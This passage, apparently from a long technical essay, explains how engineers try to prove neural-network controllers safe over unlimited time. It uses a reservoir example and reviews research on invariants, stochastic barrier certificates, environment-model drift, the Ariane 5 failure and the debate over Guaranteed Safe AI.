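- Bouncing ball: The network must keep a ball bouncing by hitting it. The program proved all 11 networks safe.
- Cruise control: The program proved 20 of 22 networks safe.
- Cart-pole: The network must keep a pole upright on a moving cart. The program proved four of six networks safe when they acted every millisecond, and three of six when they acted every 20 milliseconds.

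The cruise-control networks were trained on episodes of at most 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds of driving. In the successful proofs, the enclosures stopped growing after 467 steps on average, and these proofs cover a drive of any length. The networks they cover had therefore learned behaviour that stays safe beyond the length of their training episodes, at least in the model.

The proofs were sensitive to sensor errors. When the measured distance could be wrong by five centimetres and the measured speed by five centimetres per second, the program proved only five of the 22 cruise-control networks safe. Bacci and colleagues conclude that few of the networks remained safe, but their method can't show that a network is unsafe. It can fail to find a proof because the enclosures are too large or because the five-minute time limit runs out, so some of the other 17 may have been safe.

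The cart-pole proofs also omit part of the usual task, which is to keep the cart on a track of finite length. The researchers let the cart roll any distance and proved only that the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright.

### Learning the invariant

A program can also learn an invariant from examples. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) train a second neural network that takes a state and outputs a number. The candidate invariant is the set of states for which this number is zero or more.

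A learner trains the second network to put initial states inside the set and unsafe states outside it. A verifier then searches for a counterexample, such as a state inside the set from which one step leads outside. If it finds one, the learner adds it to the training data and retrains the network. If the verifier proves that there are no counterexamples, the set is an inductive invariant that contains no unsafe states.

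The controllers in this work were Bayesian neural networks. Each weight has a probability distribution, and the controller draws new weights for every decision. If the distributions are normal, a weight can take any value, so there is usually a tiny chance of an unsafe action at each step. Lechner and colleagues therefore discarded draws too far from the mean. The verifier then had to cover every combination of the remaining values.

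The proof therefore applies to an altered controller. In one case, the widest verified range was half a standard deviation on either side of the mean, which excludes about 62% of the draws of each weight if the distribution is normal. In the other cases, the verified ranges were one and a half or two standard deviations.

The systems were small, with two or three state variables and 16 hidden neurons in each controller. The networks that represented the invariants had 12 or 32. The researchers tested two controllers for each of three tasks, and the results depended heavily on the training data:

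- Without retraining on counterexamples, five of the six searches failed.
- With retraining, but starting only from samples of initial and unsafe states, the two searches for a collision-avoidance task failed.
- All six succeeded when the program also simulated short runs from random states and labelled each state by whether its run became unsafe. These searches took between 40 seconds and 15 minutes.

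A search that reaches its time limit returns "unsafe", but this only means that the program didn't find an invariant. Lechner and colleagues did not give a method for proving that a range of weights is unsafe, and left this to future work. Their world model also has no disturbances, since the next state depends only on the present state and the action. To use the method at the reservoir, the builders would have to add the river to the verifier's search.

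### Splitting the check between two tools

Zhou and Tripakis leave the choice of invariant to the user and concentrate on making the step check faster. They introduce an intermediate condition, called a bridge, that limits which outputs the network can give in which states. The check then has two parts:

- Network: for every state in Inv, the state and the network's output satisfy the bridge.
- Environment: from every state and output that satisfy the bridge, every possible next state is in Inv.

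A network verifier handles the part about the network, and an SMT solver handles the part about the environment. Together, their results imply the step obligation.

A program proves the invariant by splitting it into smaller ranges wherever the check fails. Suppose the network verifier finds that the reservoir network always changes the level by at most ten centimetres. That isn't enough, because at x = 1 the network might raise the level by ten centimetres while the river adds six. So the program looks at smaller ranges. For levels between 0.5 and 1, suppose the verifier finds that g(x) is between −0.1 and −0.04. The next level could still be 1 − 0.04 + 0.06 = 1.02, so the program splits this range at 0.75. For the upper half, the verifier now finds that g(x) is at most −0.07, which limits the next level to 0.99. For the lower half, the earlier bound already limits it to 0.77, so both halves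 pass.

The test task was to move an object in a plane while keeping it inside a rectangle. The proposed invariant was a slightly smaller rectangle. Zhou and Tripakis tried networks with two layers of between 32 and 1,024 neurons each. The SMT solver Z3, given the whole check at once, took 52 seconds for the smallest network and 20 minutes for the network with two layers of 56 neurons, and it reached the one-hour limit for every larger network. The split check took at most about three seconds for any network. In a second version of the task, the environment could reduce each movement by up to half, and the longest check took just over five seconds.

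For one network, with two layers of 128 neurons, the program showed that the smaller rectangle was not inductive. Another invariant might still have worked.

These times would probably be longer for a system with many state variables. Each split halves every variable's range, which produces four parts with two variables but 1,024 with ten. The method therefore works much better for large networks than for environments with many variables. It can also keep splitting forever, although it didn't in the tests.

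### Reusing a proof about the environment

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from a control envelope, a rule that permits a range of actions in each state. The envelope comes with a proof, done in a prover such as KeYmaera X, that any controller that follows the rule keeps the system safe for ever. Engineers then need to check only that the network follows the rule in every state of the invariant, so they can avoid analysing the physical system again for each new network.

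Suppose the town wants the half-metre limit. The builders can prove that the level stays within it if the agent always chooses a change u with |x + u| ≤ 0.44, because the river adds at most 0.06. For the network they then need to show that

|x + g(x)| ≤ 0.44 whenever |x| ≤ 0.5.

This check doesn't include the river. If the builders retrain the network, they can keep the proof about the envelope and repeat only this check.

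For vehicles, such rules usually contain conditions with curved boundaries, such as v² ≤ 2bd, but standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a tool that approximates each curve with straight segments and passes the result to a network verifier. If the verifier reports a possible violation, the tool checks it against the original condition to remove false alarms caused by the approximation.

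Their main test used networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, such as by climbing or descending. The networks have 270 neurons, and the researchers examined eight cases that differed in the advice the pilot had previously been given. They took the envelope and the invariant from an earlier proof and assumed the other aircraft was flying level.

Only two of the eight cases were safe, those in which the previous advice was not to climb or not to descend. In the other six, the tool listed every region of the input space in which the network violated the rule, between 5,259 and 49,428 regions per case. Some of these violations led to near-collisions, although an action outside an envelope doesn't always lead to a crash. In one example, the network's advice changed from climbing to descending, and the aircraft came dangerously close to each other six seconds later.

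Even in the two cases with positive results, the researchers found violations when the other aircraft could climb or descend. The proofs also leave out the message "clear of conflict", so they don't rule out a network that gives no warning when it should.

Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. It performed very well on average, and they discovered only when they attempted a proof that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

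### The scale reachable in 2026

The table compares the tests. The run times come from different computers and tasks, so they give only a rough idea of the effort.

| Work | State variables | Largest controller tested | Time for a successful proof | What people had to supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacci and colleagues | 2 to 6 | Two layers of 64 neurons | 40 to 174 seconds on average, depending on the task | Suitable shapes for the enclosures |
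| Lechner and colleagues | 2 or 3 | 16 neurons | 40 seconds to 15 minutes, with simulated runs | The size of the network that represents the invariant |
| Zhou and Tripakis | 2 | Two layers of 1,024 neurons | Up to about 5 seconds | The invariant |
| Teuber and colleagues, aircraft test | 3 | Six layers of 45 neurons | 17 to 21 minutes | A proved envelope and its invariant |

Larger networks appear in reports on a different problem, local robustness, which is whether small changes to one particular input can change the output. According to Teuber and colleagues, such checks sometimes scale to hundreds of thousands of neurons but cover only tiny parts of the input space. A step check, by contrast, has to cover the whole invariant.

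Zhou and Tripakis computed their bounds with a tool that follows ranges of values through a network layer by layer. In the tests that Marzari and colleagues report in their survey of July 2026, methods of this type consistently outperform exact solvers as the number of checks grows. The survey also describes newer research that, like the work of Lechner's group, trains a neural network to serve as a certificate, such as a barrier function, and then verifies it. This approach can give guarantees over long horizons, but it adds another neural network to verify.

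Most of the tools still analyse one decision at a time, and only one of the formal methods in the survey's main table handles many steps. Marzari and colleagues call scalability the main bottleneck for many-step proofs and note that the field has no standard benchmarks for them, so it is hard to say exactly how large a controller researchers can now prove safe for unlimited time.

Faster approximate methods don't remove the bottleneck, because an invariant has to exclude every input that leads to an unsafe output. For an aircraft-advice task, an exact method took 106 minutes to map all such inputs, while an approximate one mapped 91% of them in 13 seconds. The partial map is still useful for deciding where a network needs more training.

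Large language models are much further from having such proofs. The largest network in the table has about a million weights, while Llama-3.1-8B, the small language model that Wei and colleagues used to suggest invariants, has eight billion, about 7,600 times as many.

Language models pose difficulties besides their size. They are transformers, which use operations called attention and softmax to set how much each part of a text influences the others. Marzari and colleagues point out that these operations don't produce linear pieces, so methods that depend on such pieces don't apply directly. Transformers also respond to a history of varying length. For a reservoir agent built on one, the state would have to include all the text the model can still use, such as old weather reports and messages from operators. The world model would have to describe every message that could arrive next, and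 the invariant would have to remain true after each one. A proved guard between the model and the gate, like the one on chemical releases, is more realistic.

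## What randomness does to the guarantee

Every proof about the reservoir so far has assumed a hard limit on how much the river can change the water level in an hour. Rainfall records rarely establish such a limit, but they do show that large changes are rarer than small ones, so an engineer may prefer to describe the hourly change w by a probability distribution.

### How small risks accumulate

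Suppose each step has a chance p of going wrong, independently of the others. The system gets through n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When np is small, this probability is about np. A risk of one in a million per hour grows to 23% over 30 years. To stay within the town's 1%, the agent's hourly risk must be at most 3.8 × 10⁻⁸, the same target as in the testing calculation.

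The step check for the metre limit passes for any |w| up to 0.10, because 0.9 + 0.10 = 1. Suppose w is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02 metres. Ten centimetres is then five standard deviations, and w exceeds it in either direction with probability 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, or about once in 200 years. Over the 262,980 hours in 30 years, the chance that this happens at least once is

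1 − (1 − 5.7 × 10⁻⁷)²⁶²⁹⁸⁰ ≈ 14%.

This is the chance that the river breaks the proof's assumption, which is very different from the chance of a flood. If the river adds 11 centimetres when the level is on target, the level is then 11 centimetres too high and the agent starts to correct it. The proof then applies again, because the new state satisfies |x| ≤ 1 and the step check covers every later hour until w next exceeds the bound.

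A flood would require many large inflows in close succession. With this distribution, the agent's corrections keep the standard deviation of the level below five centimetres, and the chance of passing the metre limit in 30 years is less than 10⁻⁹⁰. That figure isn't literally reliable, because it depends on the normal curve being right for inflows far beyond any on record. But a proof that treats every large inflow as a failure clearly overstates the risk.

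### A certificate for every horizon

A better proof keeps track of how dangerous each state is. Let B be a function that gives every state a number, such that

- B(s) ≥ 0 for every state s,
- B(s) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state s, and
- from every safe state, the expected value of B after one step is no higher than its present value.

The probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is then at most B(start), the value of B in the initial state.

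A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value, so B is called a supermartingale certificate. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) extended barrier certificates to random systems in this way. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the version above for systems that move in steps. The bound follows from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939.

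To see why the bound holds, suppose we freeze each run when it first becomes unsafe, so that B keeps its value from that moment. The expected value of B still never rises, so after N steps it is at most B(start). Let q be the probability that a run has become unsafe by then. Those runs have a B of at least 1 and all the others have a B of at least 0, so the expected value is at least q, and therefore q ≤ B(start). Since B(start) doesn't depend on N, the bound holds for any number of steps.

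As with an inductive invariant, the prover checks only single steps. An inductive invariant is a special case in which B is 0 inside the invariant and 1 outside it. The probability of failure is then zero.

Suppose, for example, that the river is steady but the gate is erratic. It removes a tenth of the deviation on average, but the fraction varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 0.3, so it often moves the level the wrong way. The next deviation is x′ = (0.9 + v)x, where v is the random error. Let B = x², which is at least 1 whenever the level is a metre or more from target. Its expected value after an hour is

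(0.9² + 0.3²)x² = 0.9x²,

which is never more than x². The level starts within ten centimetres of the target, so B(start) is at most 0.01. The chance that the level ever passes the metre limit is therefore at most 1%, even if the agent runs for ever.

### When the expected value can rise

The same function B doesn't work if the gate is exact and the river is random. With x′ = 0.9x + w, the expected value of B after an hour is 0.81x² + 0.0004. When the level is exactly on target, B is zero and any change in the level increases it.

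Zhi and colleagues also give a weaker condition, which lets the expected value of B rise by up to c per step. Since N steps can add at most cN, the probability of failure within N steps is at most

B(start) + cN.

The guarantee now depends again on how long the system operates. For the reservoir, c = 0.0004 and the bound reaches 100% after 2,475 hours, or 103 days.

*Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) calls such linear bounds weak and derives a bound that also accounts for the controller's pull towards safety. For the reservoir, with the same function, this bound is 1 − 0.99 × 0.9996ᴺ. It is 63% after 103 days, but after 30 years it is also practically 100%.

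A better choice of B helps much more. The table gives the linear bound for 30 years with four functions, all for the same river and agent.

| B | Largest expected rise per hour (c) | Bound on the chance of failure in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | Over 100%, so no information |
| x⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 85% |
| x⁶ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 2% |
| exp(125(x² − 1)) | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵⁶ | Less than 10⁻⁵⁰ |

The level is nearly always close to the target, where the later functions are almost zero, so the small rises there add up to very little. A poor bound may therefore result from the certificate rather than the agent.

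### Why failure is eventually certain

No choice of B can remove c altogether for this river. Suppose the chance of becoming unsafe in the next step is at least some fixed q > 0 from every safe state. The chance of surviving n steps is then at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. Failure is certain in the long run, so any certificate that held forever would have B(start) ≥ 1.

A normally distributed w satisfies this condition because it has no upper limit. Even when the level is exactly on target, there is a chance of about 10⁻⁵⁴⁵ that the river moves it by more than a metre in one hour. Cosner and colleagues point out that if each step adds unbounded noise, the system will eventually leave any bounded safe set, because sooner or later one draw will be large enough to force it out. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025)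 notes that invariance generally fails under normally distributed disturbances, and instead bounds the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed number of steps.

The erratic gate also has unbounded noise, but its errors shrink as the level approaches the target. The chance of failure in the next hour can therefore be arbitrarily small, so no fixed positive q is a lower bound on that chance for every state.

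Researchers have sometimes missed this difficulty. A 2021 paper on continuous-time systems claimed to guarantee safety for all time with probability 1, and five later papers relied on the result. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) showed that the result was false. The counterexample was Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, with no controller. If the safe states are the numbers from zero up, the walk meets the theorem's condition, but a walk that starts at zero has an even chance of being negative at any given later time.

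The mistake in the 2021 proof was in an induction that divided time into successive intervals and showed that safety carried over from each interval to the next. For Brownian motion, these intervals have no length and all fall at the same moment, so even infinitely many of them don't cover any later time. An hourly model avoids this problem because n steps always take n hours.

So and colleagues also proved that a different condition does give safety with probability 1. It requires the push away from the boundary to grow without limit as the system approaches it, and fast enough compared with the noise. A real gate can't provide an unlimited push because it can only open so far.

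### How long eventual failure takes

A system that is certain to fail eventually may still be good enough for 30 years. In *Metastable Walking Machines*, Byl and Tedrake (2009) studied walking robots that are sure to fall but can walk for a very long time first, and they call such systems metastable. Their simplest model is a wheel with eight spokes and no rim, which rolls downhill from spoke to spoke. The slope averages eight degrees and varies randomly at each step. With a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, the wheel takes 643,600 steps on average before it fails.

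After a few steps the wheel's initial speed hardly matters, so its risk per step is nearly constant. If the reservoir agent had the same risk per hour, its average time to failure would be 73 years. Even with that average, the chance of a failure within a 30-year service life would be 34%.

The average also depends heavily on the amount of noise. Byl and Tedrake's model of a two-legged walker took about 180,000 steps before falling when the slope had a standard deviation of half a degree, but a few hundred at most when the standard deviation was one degree. Builders who underestimate the river's variability could therefore overestimate the time to failure by a factor of hundreds.

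### Results for neural controllers

Zhi and colleagues applied these certificates to neural networks that control four standard test systems, including a pendulum and a cart-pole. The randomness was in the sensors, which added an error of limited size to each reading. Their tool tries to prove three things in turn:

1. The system is safe for ever, whatever the errors.
2. The system is safe for ever with at least some useful probability.
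3. The system is safe for a limited time with at least some probability.

Each certificate is itself a neural network, which the tool trains and then verifies.

With small errors, the tool could often prove the first claim. In two cases, simulations showed no failures but the tool couldn't find an ordinary certificate. It succeeded with the counterpart of k-induction for k = 2, which looks two steps ahead. With larger errors, it had to certify bounds on probabilities instead. These bounds always enclosed the simulated results, but the lower bounds on the probability of staying safe for ever approached zero. The only useful guarantees left are those for a limited time, though a lower bound of zero doesn't prove that the system will fail.

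The version with k steps also works for probabilities. It lets the expected value of B rise by up to c in a single step, provided that it doesn't rise over k steps as a whole. The chance of ever failing is then at most

kB(start) + k(k − 1)c/2.

This bound also doesn't depend on the horizon N, but it is looser because B(start) is multiplied by k. With k = 2, the tool produced certificates 25% faster on average than with the ordinary conditions.

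Zhi and colleagues got tighter bounds by also training each certificate to match simulated failure rates. They report average improvements of 47.5% for lower bounds and 31.7% for upper bounds, although their introduction gives 47.5% as the maximum. The simulations can't invalidate the guarantee, because the tool still verifies the finished certificate. The published bounds are averages over 10,000 starting states, so the guarantee for a particular starting state may be weaker.

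The time horizon matters less for a task that ends. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) trained networks to guide an agent through nine rooms without touching a wall, while random noise disturbed each movement. The expected value of their certificates must fall until the agent arrives, so they bound the total risk of the journey without a time limit.

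The researchers couldn't verify a single network for the whole journey, so they split it into shorter trips between rooms. They guaranteed a success probability of at least 57.7% for one trip and 75.1% for another. The guarantee for the whole journey is the product of the guarantees for its trips, so three trips at 75% each would give only 42%. The agent never hit a wall in the plotted runs, which suggests that the true probabilities were much higher than the guaranteed ones.

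Other methods fix the horizon from the start. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider networks that choose their actions at random. They group similar states, follow the groups for k steps, and compute an upper bound on the probability of failure within that time. The computation grows with k, which is a serious drawback for an agent that will take 263,000 steps. According to Zhi and colleagues, an earlier method of this kind could take 50 minutes to cover seven steps.

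*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains neural certificates for systems that move randomly in continuous time, and can train the controller along with the certificate. One of its methods handles systems with at least ten state variables, compared with two or three in much of the earlier work. This method checks the certificate's conditions on random samples, so its guarantee is "probably approximately correct", meaning there is a small chance that the certificate is worse than claimed. More samples can reduce that chance. The paper also offers a method with hard guarantees, which leave no such chance.

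## The environment model inside the proof

Every proof about the reservoir takes a description of the river as given, either a hard limit on the hourly change or a probability distribution. The theorem that the builders have proved is therefore conditional. Let xₖ be the deviation after k hours, and wₖ the change that the river, the rain and the town cause in hour k. The theorem reads:

if |x₀| ≤ 1 and |wₖ| ≤ 0.06 for every k from 1 to n, then |xₙ| ≤ 1.

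This is true for every n, so the proof covers any length of operation. But guaranteeing safety for 30 years requires w to stay within its limit in each of about 263,000 hours, and the guarantee no longer applies once w exceeds that limit.

A history variable makes this exact. Let the variable ok be true at the start, and let it become false for good in the first hour in which |w| exceeds 0.06. Even in a model that puts no limit on the river at all, the following condition is inductive:

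if ok, then |x| ≤ 1.

While ok remains true, the river has kept to its limit and the usual calculation applies. Once ok is false, the condition is true at any level, even during a flood. After a violation, the operators need a new reason to expect the river to keep to its limit, even if the level is still within a metre and the theorem could apply again.

### The margin in the step check

The builders assumed a limit of six centimetres an hour, but the step check passes for any bound W up to 0.10 metres, because 0.9 + 0.10 = 1. The river can therefore exceed the builders' figure by up to four centimetres an hour and the one-metre limit will still hold.

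Slow growth can use up this margin. Suppose storms get heavier and the largest hourly disturbance grows by 3% a year. After t years it is 0.06 × 1.03ᵗ, which reaches 0.10 when

t = ln(0.10/0.06)/ln 1.03 ≈ 17.3.

The step check thus fails after about 17 years. For the guarantee to last 30 years, growth would have to stay below about 1.7% a year. A one-year trial would hardly help the builders tell these rates apart, because growth of 3% raises the limit by less than two millimetres in the first year.

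A failed step check doesn't mean that a flood follows at once. After about 20 and a half years, the largest disturbance is 0.11 metres. If the level starts on target and the river then adds 11 centimetres every hour, the deviation after n hours is

1.1 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ),

which passes one metre in the 23rd hour. If the level is already at the edge, one such hour is enough, since 0.9 + 0.11 = 1.01. A storm that stays at full strength for 23 hours may be rare, and the agent may reach retirement without meeting one. The builders would then have been lucky, because their proof stopped applying years earlier.

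### How an environment departs from its model

Heavier storms break the proof by pushing w above its assumed bound, although the equation still has the right form. Operators can check for this by computing w = x′ − 0.9x from each pair of consecutive hourly readings, provided that the sensor is accurate.

A change in the gate's response is harder to recognise. Suppose silt and wear reduce the fraction of the deviation that the gate removes from 0.1 to k. The next deviation is then (1 − k)x + w, and the step check requires W ≤ k. If inflow changes the level by at most six centimetres per step, the gate can lose up to 40% of its effect and still pass the check. If it loses half, so that k = 0.05, a constant worst-case inflow takes the level from the target past the metre limit in 35 hours. Operators who still compute w as x′ − 0.9x will then mistake the gate's lost effect for extra water, overestimating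 the inflow by five centimetres when the level is a metre too high.

The two kinds of drift also reduce the same margin. The step check passes for 51 years if the only change is that the largest disturbance grows by 1% a year, and for almost 34 years if the only change is that the gate loses 1.5% of its strength a year. If both happen, the check fails after about 20 years. A hydrologist and a mechanic could each correctly report that the drift they studied would not cause a problem by itself during the agent's service, but the town would still lose its guarantee.

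Sometimes the model leaves out a variable that matters. The reservoir model assumes that a given level and gate setting always allow the same range of next levels. Suppose the river adds at most six centimetres an hour when the surrounding land is dry, but up to twelve after a week of rain has soaked it. If the builders measured the river only in dry years, the six-centimetre limit matched everything they saw. The proof can fail even if the river's behaviour hasn't drifted, because the model omitted soil moisture from the start. The ground also stays soaked for a while, so large inflows arrive one after another, while the level is already high.

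Other people may adapt to the agent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely in tests. Its record may stop being a good guide once human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. Similarly, suppose the owners of another dam, upstream of the reservoir, have always released water slowly for fear of flooding the town. After watching the agent hold the level steady for five years, they begin to release water in bursts when electricity prices are high. The bursts add as much as five centimetres an hour, which raises the largest disturbance from 6 to 11. No record from before the agent's arrival could have contained them, because the owners changed their behaviour in response to the agent's success.

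Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend assuming that conditions will shift, since the use of powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. They suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to cover them all. For the upstream dam, the builders could base the set on how much water its gates can physically release. This limit holds whatever the owners want, at least until they install larger gates.

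Some assumptions about an agent's surroundings are false from the first step. For example, Anthropic, an AI developer, disclosed in July 2026 that misconfigured evaluations of its models had reached real organisations.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to an assumption about the range of one variable.

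The rocket had two inertial reference systems, units that measure its orientation and movement. One was active and the other was on standby, and both ran practically the same software as on the older Ariane 4. The part of the software that aligned the unit before launch computed a quantity that depended on horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. On an Ariane 4 flight, the quantity stayed below this limit with an adequate margin. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the quantity exceeded the limit about 37 seconds into the sequence.

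The software's specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any such error. This rule suited random hardware faults, which a backup unit can cover, but the standby unit had the same software and had just failed for the same reason, much like the four generator control units on the Boeing 787. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

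The engineers had looked for errors of this type and found seven variables that might not fit when converted. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80%, reasoning that these three were physically limited or had a large margin. But the Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this, and no one had fully analysed what values the variable that caused the failure could take after lift-off. The assumption was true on Ariane 4, but the engineers didn't know exactly why, so they couldn't tell that it would no longer hold on the new rocket.

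The calculation wasn't needed in flight. It ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off because this let Ariane 4 restart the countdown quickly after a late halt. Launch teams had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need it, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would have common software.

Suppose the engineers had proved that the variable always fits into 16 bits, using the Ariane 4 trajectory as their environment model. The proof would have been correct, but it would not have applied to Ariane 5. It could still have helped, because someone would have had to write down the permitted range of horizontal velocities as an assumption, and a reviewer could then have compared that range with the new trajectory. In fact, the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory data out of the unit's specification.

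The Inquiry Board recommended putting the trajectory data into specifications and test requirements, and identifying every implicit assumption the flight software made about the values it received. It also asked for a declaration of limits for every mission-critical device. More realistic testing would also have helped, because the project's full-flight simulations used a software stand-in for the inertial units. When investigators later ran the real software on the recorded trajectory, it failed as it had in flight.

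### Guaranteed Safe AI

Engineers can measure a rocket's trajectory before they reuse its software, but a general-purpose AI system affects many things, including people, that nobody can describe so precisely. Researchers disagree about whether proofs like the one for the reservoir can make such systems safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems can be given safety guarantees, and call their family of approaches Guaranteed Safe AI. Each approach has three components: a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification relative to the model. The guarantee can be a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. Under their definition, the world model must cover every possible future effect of the AI and its environment that bears on the specification. Where feasible, the model should allow for more than can really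 happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0, which is no model at all, to Level 5, which is a proof of safety in all possible worlds and so needs no model. A black-box simulator trained on data is at Level 1, and a model that human experts have fully audited is at Level 3. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. One system can combine several levels, for instance with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of its users. Dalrymple and colleagues expect models that engineers write by hand to reach Level 4 or 5. But writing a model by hand isn't enough to reach those levels. The six centimetres in the reservoir model came from records of the river, not from physics.

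If we leave probabilities aside, a model whose states are simpler than the real ones is sound when it can match every step of the real system. Suppose the model state a describes the real state s. If the real system can move from s to s′, the model must be able to move from a to some state a′ that describes s′. Every real run then has a counterpart in the model, so a safety proof carries over to the real system as long as the model treats as unsafe every state that describes an unsafe real state.

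The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objected that this architecture moves the problem without solving it, because the developers still have to convince everyone else that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would prefer them to spend their time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. He also pointed out that some of reality is unknown as well as complicated. For example, biologists had recently found self-assembling structures in the human gut and had little idea what they do. Hatfield-Dodds, speaking only for himself, said that he likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, but he objected to exaggerated claims about what it can achieve.

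Andrew Dickson made a similar objection in an essay that *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes at length. His example is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the spacecraft would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail. Dickson thinks proofs about the physical world can at best cover rough approximations over short periods. He adds that a prover would need detailed data about the world's present state, which is often impossible to collect.

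*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but denies that the model has to be exact. A model may specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature, and it may be enough for the proof. Such a model doesn't need complete data about the present either, because it can allow for a range of starting states. The reservoir proof, for example, doesn't predict the inflow for any hour, and it covers any starting level within a metre of the target.

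The post applies the same idea to viruses. Dickson had argued that predicting the harm a virus can do would require simulating an entire human body. According to the post, it is enough to check each protein the virus can make against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. The test would also reject some harmless sequences, including useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't have to predict the course of an illness.

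### Soundness as an empirical claim

The reply is right that a sound model can be much simpler than the world. But "the temperature stays below 50 degrees" is still a claim about the world, and no proof inside the model can establish it. However many lower readings we have taken, a single reading of 51 would refute it. The virus test also depends on a claim about the world, that a sequence can do harm only if its own proteins get it into a cell. If someone can insert the sequence into cells by other means, the claim is false and the test is unsound.

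The difficulty is greatest when people take a bound from records. Suppose the builders have 40 years of measurements and set W at the largest change they contain. Even if the climate never changes, each of the 70 years made up of those 40 and the agent's 30 is equally likely to contain the largest change of all. The chance that it falls during the agent's service is

30/(40 + 30) ≈ 43%.

To reduce this to 1%, the builders would need 2,970 years of records. Littlewood and Strigini's observer needed as many failure-free years, because both calculations extrapolate from the past alone. The reservoir's margin helps, since the proof holds up to 10 centimetres and the builders assumed six. How much it helps depends on how quickly the probability of extreme inflows falls with their size, which is another assumption about the river.

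A physical argument can support a limit on inflow better than records can. If all the water reaches the reservoir through a tunnel, the tunnel's width and the pressure behind it limit the inflow whatever the weather. The builders can measure the tunnel, and they know what would make the limit fail. This supports the view in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the approach is best suited to fields with a solid scientific understanding and no dominant chaotic effects. The post suggests electrical grids and supply chains, and describes safe chatbots as a poor fit because natural language is too open-ended.

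It is easy to settle for a model that works well in practice but is not sound enough for a proof, as one of the post's own examples shows. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, and three additional springs approximated it well enough for the robot to beat most humans. But as the post acknowledges, nobody has certified how large the error of this approximation can be.

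This also weakens one of Dalrymple and colleagues' replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI is dangerous only if it can make complicated plans that reliably work, and that if such planning is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But a planner only needs to predict what will happen along one course of events, and it can choose one that is easy to predict. A safety proof has to cover every course that the environment and the AI can take, so the existence of good planners doesn't show that sound models are within reach.

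Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the proof covers n steps, the system meets its specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This is the earlier formula for small hourly risks. ε must be an upper bound on the chance that the model makes an error in any hour, given that it has been right until then. The builders still have to obtain that bound. If storms become heavier or the gate wears out, the risk rises with time, and a bound from the first year is too low for the last.

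Their most general reply is that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Ariane 5 supports this, because a written range of velocities would have given reviewers something to check. But people can only write down the assumptions they are aware of. The reservoir's builders would write |w| ≤ 0.06 but might not think to add "the ground is dry".

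Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, made a stronger form of this objection, arguing that nobody can prove safety in an open world because the proof would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers partly that specifications can be modest and need only rule out certain states in a particular setting. But the metre limit is already that modest, and an unforeseen inflow can still break its proof. The post also relies on monitors and short-horizon guarantees, which limit how long a wrong model can go unnoticed.

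### The price of a wide bound

If the builders doubt their figure for the river, they can choose a larger one. A model that allows 25 centimetres an hour is more likely to be sound than one that allows six. But the agent must be safe under everything the model allows, and the gate can change the level by at most ten centimetres an hour, so it could not offset 25.

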